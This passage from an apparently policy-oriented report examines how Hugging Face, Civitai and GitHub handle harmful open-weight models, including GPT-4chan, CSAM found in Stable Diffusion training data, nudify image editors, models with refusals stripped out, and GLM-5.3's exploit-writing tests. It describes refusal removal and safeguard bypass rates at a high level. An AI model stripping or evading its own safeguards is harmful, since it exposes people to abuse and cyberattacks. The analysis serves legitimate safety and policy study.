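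Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected on the model's discussion page and on Twitter. She said that Kilcher had experimented on people without consent or ethical oversight and had then made the model available to everyone. Kilcher described the experiment as a prank and asked his critics to identify anyone it had hurt. He also argued that the model had some scientific interest because it did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

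Hugging Face first stopped running the model on its own servers and restricted downloads. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, criticized the 4chan experiment but saw some value in letting researchers examine such a model. A few days later the company disabled downloads entirely. People had already made copies, which continued to circulate through file sharing and the Internet Archive.

When Hugging Face stopped running the model, casual visitors could no longer generate abuse there with a few clicks. Disabling downloads affected people willing to install the model themselves, but they could soon get it elsewhere, so this step mainly ended the company's own part in distributing it.

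Hugging Face was also judging more than the model file. Part of the objection concerned the training data, but much of it concerned what Kilcher had done with the bots. Hugging Face later wrote in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it pays attention to a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people use it. This approach lets a moderator take account of an irresponsible release. It also means that two identical sets of weights could be treated differently because their uploaders behaved differently, even though a later user could do the same damage with either.

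GPT-4chan was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use model. It caused trouble only by writing abusive posts quickly, which required no special capability.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The AI company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on Hugging Face in October 2022. The first complaint came almost at once from Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing power behind the Stable Diffusion models. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face put a notice on the page saying that the rights were in dispute and waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI soon dropped the complaint, and the model stayed up.

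The more serious problem was in the training data, which included images from LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion captioned web links compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel ran the links through systems that recognize known abuse images and searched for similar pictures. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

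That is about one suspected entry in every 1.8 million. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence on the model's ability to produce sexual pictures of children, but he did not conclude that they were the main reason for it, because a model that has learned about children and about sexual content separately can combine them. One objection to Stable Diffusion 1.5 was that its developers had trained it partly on records of real children's abuse, and another was that people could use it to make new abuse images. Cleaning the dataset would answer the first objection in future models but might do little to address the second.

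Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures to them. LAION took its dataset offline that month. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, after using lists from child-protection organizations to remove 2,236 links.

Hugging Face kept the model available until Runway removed it, along with the rest of its models on the platform, in late August 2024, more than eight months after Thiel's report. Runway did not publicly connect the removal with the abuse images. Other users uploaded the same weights to Hugging Face again, and people continued to download them.

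Hugging Face did not remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular general-purpose model, in response to a published finding of child-abuse images in its training data and an explicit recommendation to stop distribution. The platform may have had good reasons. Researchers and hobbyists had built many other models and programs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of them harmless, and removing it would have affected them. It was also unclear whether the weights legally "contained" the abuse images, and Hugging Face could not check this by opening a file.

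Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, a little-used model, within days of complaints about its author's conduct, but left a heavily used model up after a much graver finding. Popularity may explain some of the difference. If so, platforms will find it hardest to act on the most widely used models.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai became popular largely because of its add-ons. These small models change the output of a large image generator such as Stable Diffusion, for instance by making it draw in a certain style or reproduce a particular person's face. Many depicted actresses, influencers and other real women. Civitai's rules forbade using them for sexual images, but users could download an add-on and combine it at home with a generator made for pornography.

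From 2023, journalists repeatedly reported on sexual images that users were making on Civitai. In December 2023, after some of these reports, the cloud company OctoML, which had been running the site's image generator, stopped working with Civitai. Civitai found other suppliers and continued to host add-ons for generating images of real people.

Payment companies had more influence. Civitai sells memberships and a virtual currency that users spend on generating images, and most customers paid by card. In April 2025 it tightened its rules on sexual content, banning depictions of incest and self-harm, among other things. In May it announced it would remove all models intended to depict real people. It told users the change was necessary to continue talks with payment companies that specialize in riskier businesses. Its existing card processor, which was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit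 content, withdrew anyway for that reason, and Civitai stopped taking card payments that month.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that the ban led to the deletion of at least 50,000 models. Neither press coverage nor individual complaints had produced nearly as large a change in the previous two years. Payment pressure may not have been Civitai's only reason for the ban, since President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual intimate imagery, in May 2025.

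Civitai gave uploaders short notice before it removed the models. Users were already organizing on the chat service Discord to save copies, and the announcement sped them up. They uploaded thousands of the models to Hugging Face. Some notice is fair to people who uploaded harmless work, but here it also gave users time to move the material Civitai was trying to remove. Hugging Face's rules against nonconsensual sexual content did not keep these add-on models out, perhaps because a model that reproduces a woman's face contains no sexual images and can also make ordinary portraits.

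A payment company is powerful because it can cut off all of a site's income without identifying a model that breaks a rule, proving that anything is illegal or hearing an appeal. That makes it a poor judge of individual models. A processor worried about its reputation has reason to avoid an entire category, including lawful material. Civitai's processor left even as the site was removing the models most likely to harm real people.

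Pressure from card processors would probably work less well on GitHub and Hugging Face than on Civitai, which depended on individual customers paying by card for a service closely associated with sexual images. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face sells services to companies and has agreed to become part of NVIDIA. A card processor could inconvenience them but could hardly threaten their survival. It would also have less reason to act against hacking models, which are less embarrassing to a payment company than pornography.

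### A hacking model removed in October 2026

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that could build working attacks on Firefox. The uploader had stripped out the model's refusals and advertised the result for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the removal on November 11 in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the newsletter Transformer, and described several similar models that were still on Hugging Face.

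One of them was another version of GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, also without its usual refusals. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The same account offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Other accounts openly promoted their models for offensive security work. The creators of one of these models said they had tested it by having it write ransomware and keyloggers.

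Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. His article cannot have caused the removal, which came about a month earlier, and no complainant has come forward. Hugging Face had not published a new rule either, as ConductAtlas recorded no change between its captures of the content policy on August 22 and October 21.

The most likely explanation is how the uploader advertised the model. Hugging Face bans content designed for unauthorized access, and an uploader's statement that a model is for hacking proves that design in a way that a file of weights cannot. The uploader's other version of GLM-5.3 had a less incriminating description. This explanation would be consistent with how GitHub judges projects, but it does not account for the other models openly advertised for hacking. Perhaps nobody had reported them, or perhaps Hugging Face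 accepted that "offensive security" often means authorized testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems.

If advertising was the deciding factor, an uploader can easily get around the rule by giving the same weights a dull name and not mentioning attacks. Enforcement would still help by making beginners who search for a hacking model less likely to find one. It would not hinder skilled attackers, who know that a model without refusals will help them whatever its page says. In September, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that removing its safety restrictions made it comply with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

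People who know the technique disagree about whether platforms should host models altered with it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine." A model may refuse legitimate questions about security, medicine or crime, and many people who download an altered version just want answers to them. Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he was more worried about a platform giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the method, said he felt torn.

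Woodward's distinction is the right one for judging what a platform can achieve. Removing the altered copies would add a step for people who rely on someone else to strip out the refusals. How much protection that step provides depends on how many would-be attackers are unable or unwilling to take it, and no one has measured this.

### What gets a platform to act

Outsiders have prompted much of the action by platforms, and it helps if they supply links to specific models. For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, journalists at Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, some of them teenagers. The company removed some of the models but not all. It already had a policy against such material, but the journalists gave it a list of models and the prospect of bad publicity. A private person with the same complaint would have less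 leverage, and these cases do not show how platforms would respond to one.

Platforms act fastest against uploads that attack their own users. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog found an account publishing fake models on Hugging Face that stole passwords and keys from anyone who loaded them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The decision was easy because a program that steals passwords when someone opens it has no legitimate purpose. Even so, the platform had given no warning about one of the fakes.

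In these cases, Hugging Face and the other two platforms acted on an uploader's behavior, a model's stated purpose, the people it depicted or a business partner's demands. A moderator can establish these quickly by reading a page or an email. None of the three platforms removed a general-purpose model because tests had shown it was too dangerous. NTIA had asked about models that fail safety standards, and a platform that wanted to enforce such a standard would have to start evaluating what models can do.

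In November 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about its compliance with the law. Anyone who uploads a model must now first take appropriate steps to minimize the risk that people will use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Australian schoolchildren had been victims of "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and eSafety said that Hugging Face hosted models that do this.

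The new terms apply to all account holders, so one country's regulator obtained a rule for the whole platform. The regulator can also take action against Hugging Face if the company learns of a breach and fails to deal with it, which gives the rule more force than an ordinary term of service. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing the breach. Hugging Face can learn of one from a user's report or from its own safety work, but eSafety's *Hugging Face* guide for the public still notes reports of users uploading models that can generate nonconsensual material. The duty covers only child exploitation and terrorism, so it doesn't apply to a model that only writes ransomware.

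## Measurements of what platforms carry and what happens after removal

Press reports cannot show how common harmful models are, because a journalist needs only a few to write a story. Several groups of researchers have tried to count them. Most search models' names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest a harmful purpose, which misses models whose uploaders don't advertise one. A few researchers have also run the models to see what they do.

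### Image editors that undress people

In June 2026 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined Hugging Face Spaces, which are demos that let visitors use a model in a web browser. Many of them edit photographs. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model look for safeguards in the source code of those that produced images or video. About 3% checked the output before showing it, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph.

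A model can also refuse a request itself, which the code of a Space would not show. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore gave each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated photograph of a person and a six-word request to show that person topless. Seven complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like this.

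AI Forensics chose nine image editors because they ranked highly, and tested them with one prompt and one photograph. This very small test proves that seven of the models can undress a person on request, but a different photograph might have changed the result for one or two, and nine prominent models do not represent all the image editors on the platform. The result still bears directly on NTIA's question about models that fail safety standards, because a rule against editors that undress people on a plain request would have excluded most of the models tested. A milder option would be for Hugging Face to keep the files and require a filter on any Space that runs them.

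AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from such tools. The Spaces recorded what visitors typed and always returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classed 73% of these as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Recognizable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so a policy that protects only celebrities would miss most of the victims.

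Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual content, but this is doubtful. A visitor who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers deliberately recorded nothing about users, so the number of people behind the 1,081 submissions is unknown. People whose requests Gemini or ChatGPT had refused also had more reason than others to try an unfamiliar tool. The share of users with abusive aims is therefore uncertain, but the number of requests is high, with about 650 in one week to undress or sexualize someone.

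AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publishing them in late July. In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul used a system that automatically sends test images to Spaces, and still found several Spaces that would undress people in images (*Automated Detection of NCII Capability*). They gave no count and did not separate old Spaces from new ones, so their search cannot show whether Hugging Face had removed any in between.

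### Models with their refusals removed

For language models, the usual measure is the number of models with tags indicating that someone has removed the safeguards. In July 2026 Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated," "uncensored" or "heretic," Stokel-Walker reported. Heretic is Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's program for removing refusals. The platform then had about 2.9 million models, so roughly one in 450 had such a tag. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

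Researchers who searched more widely found more uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, counted 12,360 for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific uploaders, which produced 17,727 candidates. It then used GPT-5 to classify the candidates and excluded 5,367 (30%) as unrelated to safeguard removal.

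Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were original models from which someone had removed the refusals. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of those originals, and the rest were merged models and training datasets. Including the compressed copies therefore more than triples the count of original models. The total also depends on how GPT-5 classified uploaders' intentions.

A tag is weak evidence of an uploader's intent. Many people remove a model's refusals because they want answers to legitimate questions, and many tagged models come from accounts that did not remove anything. The account mradermacher, which published 36% of the compressed copies, takes public requests for models to convert and has partly automated the work. Another large account, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of which are uncensored. Such an account may use the word "uncensored" only because it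 was in the original model's name.

Tags are an even weaker guide to dangerous capability. Removing refusals makes a model answer more requests, but it doesn't add knowledge or skill. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop and far smaller than the models that worry cybersecurity agencies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, such as requests for criminal instructions. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. These figures measure only compliance, and a model can comply with a request for malware by writing a program that does not work.

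The search terms for Sokhansanj's larger sample of 8,608 repositories included "roleplay," a term many people use for ordinary interactive fiction, so the choice of keywords may have brought in irrelevant models. Keyword searches can also miss relevant models, because a capable model that rarely refused requests to begin with needs no modification and would have no tag.

Hugging Face had marked 1,916 of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (16.5%) as "Not For All Audiences," a much milder measure than removal. The figure suggests that the platform's labels overlapped very little with the researchers' idea of an uncensored model.

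### Missing documentation

Moderators who cannot tell a model's purpose from its weights depend on what the uploader has written. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected data on all 3.03 million public models that were on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found that 66.4% had a model card, while about a million had none. They checked only whether the file existed, so an empty page counted as a model card.

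The model cards that do exist often leave out information a safety reviewer would need. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarize earlier surveys, including one in which Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the European Union's documentation requirements for high-risk AI. The cards usually gave technical details but lacked most of the safety information. In another of these surveys, Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of models declared a license in a form that software could read.

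Disclosure of training data has also declined. Models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Because these percentages are weighted by downloads, they suggest that a platform requiring a full account of training data would have to turn away many of its most popular models.

Missing documentation is usually a sign of haste, so it is a poor reason to suspect any particular model. But it also helps people who have something to hide. When Transformer investigated celebrity deepfake models on Hugging Face, one file's name did not mention pornography, and the journalists inferred its purpose from other files in the same directory.

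### Image models built for prohibited uses

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied how harmful image models spread between platforms. They searched eight platforms, including Civitai, Hugging Face and CivArchive, which catalogs models from other platforms and links to stored copies. To avoid inventing their own definition of harm, they combined the written content policies of seven of the platforms (CivArchive publishes none) and counted as harmful any service that at least one policy prohibited or restricted.

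Wang and colleagues drew 99 keywords from these policies, such as "nudify" and "weapon," and entered them into each platform's search engine, which gave 42,906 candidate models. GPT-5 then read each model's title, tags, description and sample images. It kept the 28,948 that clearly generated images from text, and classed 23,947 of those as advertised for at least one harmful service. They call these models "Monets." When two people checked 500 of the classifications, GPT-5 was right 90% of the time, and about 12% of the labels it had assigned were wrong.

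The definition covers much material that many people would not call harmful. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, which Civitai permits, and 38% infringed intellectual property, often by reproducing characters from films and games. Only 935, or 4%, were for imitating real people, while 1,105 involved minors in sexual contexts. Wang and colleagues also counted different versions and copies of a model separately. On the other hand, a keyword search misses models whose uploaders avoid the keywords, so they regard their total as a lower bound.

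They also tested whether the specialized models worked as advertised. They gave harmful prompts to 170 of these models and to 18 of the general-purpose generators they were built on, then had another AI model score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general-purpose generators averaged 3.07. The specialized models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own area, or 3.49 when the prompts included the trigger words their developers recommended.

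That difference is small, which suggests that removing the specialized models would leave users with general-purpose generators that are nearly as harmful on average. But the average does not show whether a model can reproduce a particular person's face, which matters most to a victim. An add-on trained on a private person's photographs can do this, while a general-purpose generator usually cannot if she was not in its training data. Of the deepfake models that Wang and colleagues found, fifteen targeted particular content creators and were described as trained on images from the creators' social media accounts.

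### Copies of removed models

Of the 23,947 models, 40.76% were copies that a platform had labeled as coming from elsewhere. Most of these copies were on CivArchive, where every entry is a copy by design, so the figure doesn't show that nearly half of all harmful models spread between platforms. On the other seven platforms, 1,442 of 15,629 models had such a label, or about 9%.

Wang and colleagues found 8,318 harmful models on CivArchive. Of these, 997 (11.99%) were no longer on Civitai, where they had first appeared, but people could still get them through the archive. Wang and colleagues describe these 997 models as banned, although uploaders sometimes withdraw their own work.

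The 11.99% is the share of archived models that had disappeared from their original site, not the share of banned models that survive. To measure how often removal fails, a researcher would have to start with a list of removed models and look for each one elsewhere. Wang and colleagues started with models that were still available, so their data could not include any model that had vanished completely.

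CivArchive recommends Hugging Face for storage. Of the harmful models it listed, 2,099 had copies there, which Wang and colleagues traced to 3,820 files in 942 repositories belonging to just 424 accounts. Many of the harmful models that the archive kept available despite Civitai's rules were therefore stored on Hugging Face, the largest mainstream platform, which also has its own rules.

Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad models, but most of these repositories have little documentation for users to judge. Of the 942, 62% had no model card and another 18% had an empty one, while about a third of models across the whole platform have no card. Hugging Face had labeled only 11.68% of the repositories "Not For All Audiences." Some repositories are very large, including two that held the same 9,982 files, of which Wang and colleagues had identified 365 as harmful. Deleting such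 a repository would be quick, but it would also remove thousands of files that nobody had found to break a rule.

Uncensored language models are distributed in a similar way. 10a Labs found that other people repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, and that three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. These copies remain available after the original is removed, but a platform could start by removing those from a few accounts. One of the three accounts, Triangle104, had published 936 compressed copies. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data for its study. 10a Labs did not report who removed them or whether Triangle104's users found the same models elsewhere.

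### Whether removal reduces use

People who think removal is futile have good evidence that files survive it. After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, for example, other users uploaded it again. According to figures compiled by Longpre and colleagues, one copy, on a page named stable-diffusion-v1-5, received 2.4% of all downloads of models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, second only to DeepSeek-R1. Another copy, on a page with the same name plus "archive", received 1.1%.

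However, Hugging Face had not banned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and made no visible effort to stop the copies. The copies had a recognizable name, so anyone searching for the model would have found them. The case shows what happens when one account removes a model and the platform does nothing more. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a platform bans a model and enforces the ban against copies.

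Timing is the main evidence that people move models in response to a rule. On April 23, 2025, Civitai tightened its content policy. The next day CivArchive added a very large batch of models from Civitai, which made April the busiest month in Wang and colleagues' data. They call this a mass migration. But an archive can copy a model without its developer doing anything, and copying leaves the original where it was. The number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. There is also no comparison group, so CivArchive may have planned a large import for that week anyway. The users who saved models before Civitai's ban in May are better evidence because they said what they were doing and why.

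The opposing argument, a version of which GitHub made to NTIA, is that most people want a model that is easy to find and run. If a copy survives under a meaningless file name in an undocumented repository, determined users will find it through an archive or a chat group, but others will give up or never learn that it exists. On this view, removal can prevent most use of a model even if it fails to eliminate it.

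The best support comes from how programmers use uncensored language models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, around the time Ollama's registry matured and months before Heretic greatly increased the supply of models. Dolphin models accounted for 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers them by default and programmers can install them with one command. Programmers had thousands of uncensored models to choose from and often took the most convenient one. The timing might be a coincidence, though, since many kinds of AI application were multiplying in 2025.

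*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified a random sample of 331 discussions about 21 language models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing made up 28.3% of the topics raised, more than any other subject, and many of the difficulties involved Meta's gated Llama models. The discussions show that gating causes trouble for ordinary users, but not how many gave up, because people who left without posting would not appear in the sample.

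Some developers of harmful models also don't want copies to spread, because they make money from the models. Wang and colleagues linked 668 models to one business that sold custom models and displayed 914 completed orders. Four developers had filled their model descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases so that they could trace unauthorized copies and strictly moderated platforms might delete them. Removal hurts a seller who needs customers to find the model more than a hobbyist who has saved copies.

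The two arguments are compatible. There is strong evidence that copies survive removal, but only indirect evidence that fewer people use them. A platform could reasonably expect some reduction in casual use, but none of these studies supports an estimate of its size.

### A study that could measure the effect

Data is missing on a model's total downloads, including those of all its copies, before and after removal. To measure this, researchers would choose a set of models that a platform was about to remove and a set of similar age, purpose and popularity that it was going to keep. They would identify copies by comparing the weights, since names change, and follow both sets for several months on Hugging Face, CivArchive, Ollama and any other site that publishes download counts.

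Suppose two sets of models each receive a total of 1,000 downloads a week, and a platform removes the first set. The original pages then receive no downloads, and copies elsewhere receive 300. Meanwhile, downloads of the second set, which stays up, fall to 900. The first set would probably also have had about 900 without the removal, so removal cut its downloads by about 600, or two-thirds. If the copies had received close to 900, people who say that removal just moves the files elsewhere would be right.

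Civitai's users began saving models before the ban took effect, so a baseline measured after the announcement would be too high and would exaggerate the ban's effect. The researchers should also track similar models that were never removed, because a user who cannot find one undressing tool may download another.

An experiment would be more convincing. A platform with a backlog of less serious violations could randomly choose which models to delete first, which to hide from search first, and which to leave up for a month. Comparing the hidden models with the deleted ones would show how much of the effect comes from lost visibility and how much from the added work of finding another copy. It would be wrong to delay action on child abuse material or on models of identifiable victims for the sake of an experiment.

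Much of the data needed to measure what happens after a removal already exists. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs, which cover the period after Civitai's ban and let them count each user at most once a day. Outsiders have to rely on public download totals. Sokhansanj explains that these are a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a new rented server each day may download it again each time, and some repositories hide their counts.

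### How far the results apply to hacking and biology

Most of the evidence on mirrors and removal concerns sexual imagery, and it may not apply to the language models most useful for hacking, partly because their files are far larger. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 95% of the models were small add-ons, which anyone can store by the thousand. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for an individual to run at home. Fewer people can store and serve such a model, so removing it from a major platform might reduce its availability more than removing an add-on would. Removal would lose this advantage if a company in a permissive country ran the model for anyone with an account.

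Demand also differs between sexual image models and hacking models. Sexual image models have a huge audience, including hobbyists who maintain archives and customers who pay for new models. Fewer people probably look for hacking models, but some of them are professionals with money and technical skill, and removing a download page would hardly stop them. 10a Labs classed 16% of the applications in its sample as cybersecurity tools, many of which could have lawful uses.

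The ease of removing refusals does seem to carry over. The Combating Terrorism Center's article reports a pilot test of 27 models on requests related to terrorism. The two models with no safeguards left complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models is a very small sample, and the article also warns that removing refusals can make a model perform worse. Even so, a platform should not assume that refusals about weapons are harder to remove than refusals about sex.

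The largest difference is in how harm accumulates. Each person who stops making fake nudes spares some victims, so a removal that cuts use by two-thirds would do a lot of good even if every file survived somewhere. With a biological weapon, the few users who pose a threat are likely to be among the most persistent, so the same cut might hardly change the risk. None of these counts covers specialized biology models, such as those that design proteins, so they can't be used to estimate how many dangerous ones platforms carry.

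## Experiments on whether a platform can screen models for danger

To keep out dangerous models, Hugging Face would have to recognize them among roughly 3,000 new uploads a day. It could start by reading the uploader's documentation, scanning the files for malware, comparing them with files it had already banned, and working out which existing model an upload came from. It would then run the model to see what it can do, and run it again after modifying it as a user might. The first checks take seconds or minutes, but a full test of a capable model can take weeks.

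### Checks on the page and the files

A program can easily check whether an upload has a model card, a license and a declared base model. It reliably detects when these are missing but has trouble judging their content. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* analyzed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% an explicit license, 75.2% some safety-specific fields and 21.2% an acceptable use policy. Across the whole platform, about a third of models have no card, so a rule that only required a card would affect obscure uploads almost exclusively.

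The paper searched the cards for keywords to find safety information, a method that can produce false matches. Any card with a word beginning with "capabilit" counted as mentioning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and "availability" and "integrity" counted as information security. The search found 256 cards in the weapons category and 288 in the security category, but many of them may only have described what the model was good at. If a platform enforced a rule by keyword search, uploaders would soon learn which words to include.

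A language model can instead read the cards for meaning, much as GPT-5 did for Wang and colleagues' count of image models, but that still depends on uploaders telling the truth. A platform also can't assume that popular models are better documented, because among the top 500, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained.

A malware scan looks for programs hidden in a model's files. Some weight formats can hold code as well as numbers, and the code runs when someone loads the model. Software registries have long run similar scans. A platform can also require a format that stores only numbers, which removes this danger. Scanners miss some malware, and Hugging Face had given no warning about one of the password-stealing fakes that JFrog found in November. But even a perfect scanner would pass GLM-5.3, because its files contain no malware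 and the danger comes from what the model can write.

A platform can recognize exact copies of a file it has already banned by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from a file's entire contents. Different files almost never share a hash, so false matches are not a practical concern, and the platform only has to read each file once. However, any change to the weights, including compression, produces a completely different hash, so a list of the original models' hashes would have missed all the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted.

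Matching works better against people who re-upload files in bulk without altering them. Somebody still has to decide which models go on the list.

### Tracing a derivative to its source

An uploader may not know or say which model an upload came from, but the platform can often find out from the weights. It would first compare the number and size of the model's layers with those of known models, which rules out most candidates, and then compare the weights themselves. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to the original's. Developers start training from random numbers, so two separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they behave alike.

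One measure of closeness treats the two sets of weights as long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The numerator is the sum of each weight multiplied by its counterpart, and the denominator adjusts for the overall size of the weights. The result is near 1 for a lightly modified copy and near 0 for unrelated models. The platform must read both sets of weights, which can total hundreds of gigabytes, but it doesn't have to run either model. It can also compare a compressed copy after converting its weights back to ordinary numbers.

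Comparing weights misses some kinds of descent. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which can pass on skills without copying any weights. DeepSeek, for example, made its distilled models by training other developers' base models on answers from a DeepSeek model. Comparing weights could identify the base model but not the model that supplied the answers. Someone determined to hide a model's origin may also be able to disguise its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tracing models among the areas that still need technical research.

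Tracing is still worth doing because it reduces the number of expensive tests. If a platform already knows that a base model can build serious cyberattacks, it can assume the same of every close copy. It cannot assume that copies of a harmless model are also harmless, because someone may have trained a dangerous skill into one of them.

### Why refusal tests say little about open weights

A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it declines. The test is quick and cheap, and it gives useful evidence about a closed model because users can only get the answers that the developer's servers send back. But anyone with an open model's weights and a modest budget can remove its safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

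Suppose a large model refuses 95% of requests for help with hacking, and a small one that runs on a laptop refuses none. A platform that screened models by how often they refuse would keep the large model and reject the small one. But the small model is hardly a threat if the malware it writes doesn't work, and the large model could become a threat as soon as somebody altered it.

Refusals can also make a capability test misleading, because a model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Testers who want to know what an attacker could do with the model therefore have to get past the refusals first.

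Refusal tests are more useful for models that people run as uploaded, such as the image editors that AI Forensics tested. Most visitors to those models' pages use them unmodified, so the results are a good indication of the harm visitors can do with a few clicks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests advanced models, reports a model's capabilities and safeguards separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI described the results on safeguards and security as mixed. A platform deciding whether to host the weights should give the hacking result more importance, because the first modification to the model may remove its safeguards.

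### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company published its own scores for the model's hacking ability but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability.

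In one of Anthropic's tests, each model tried to write a complete exploit (a working attack) for known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, and Mythos Preview in 56, or 14%. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Vonk reports that on 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic took this as a sign that models had crossed a threshold, although GLM-5.3's four successes are limited evidence for that.

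An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This was only one session, but it is in some ways more worrying than the scores because the model could not have learned those bugs from published reports.

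Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it had an interest in this result. But others' evaluations support Anthropic's findings on capability. Earlier, on September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute put the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

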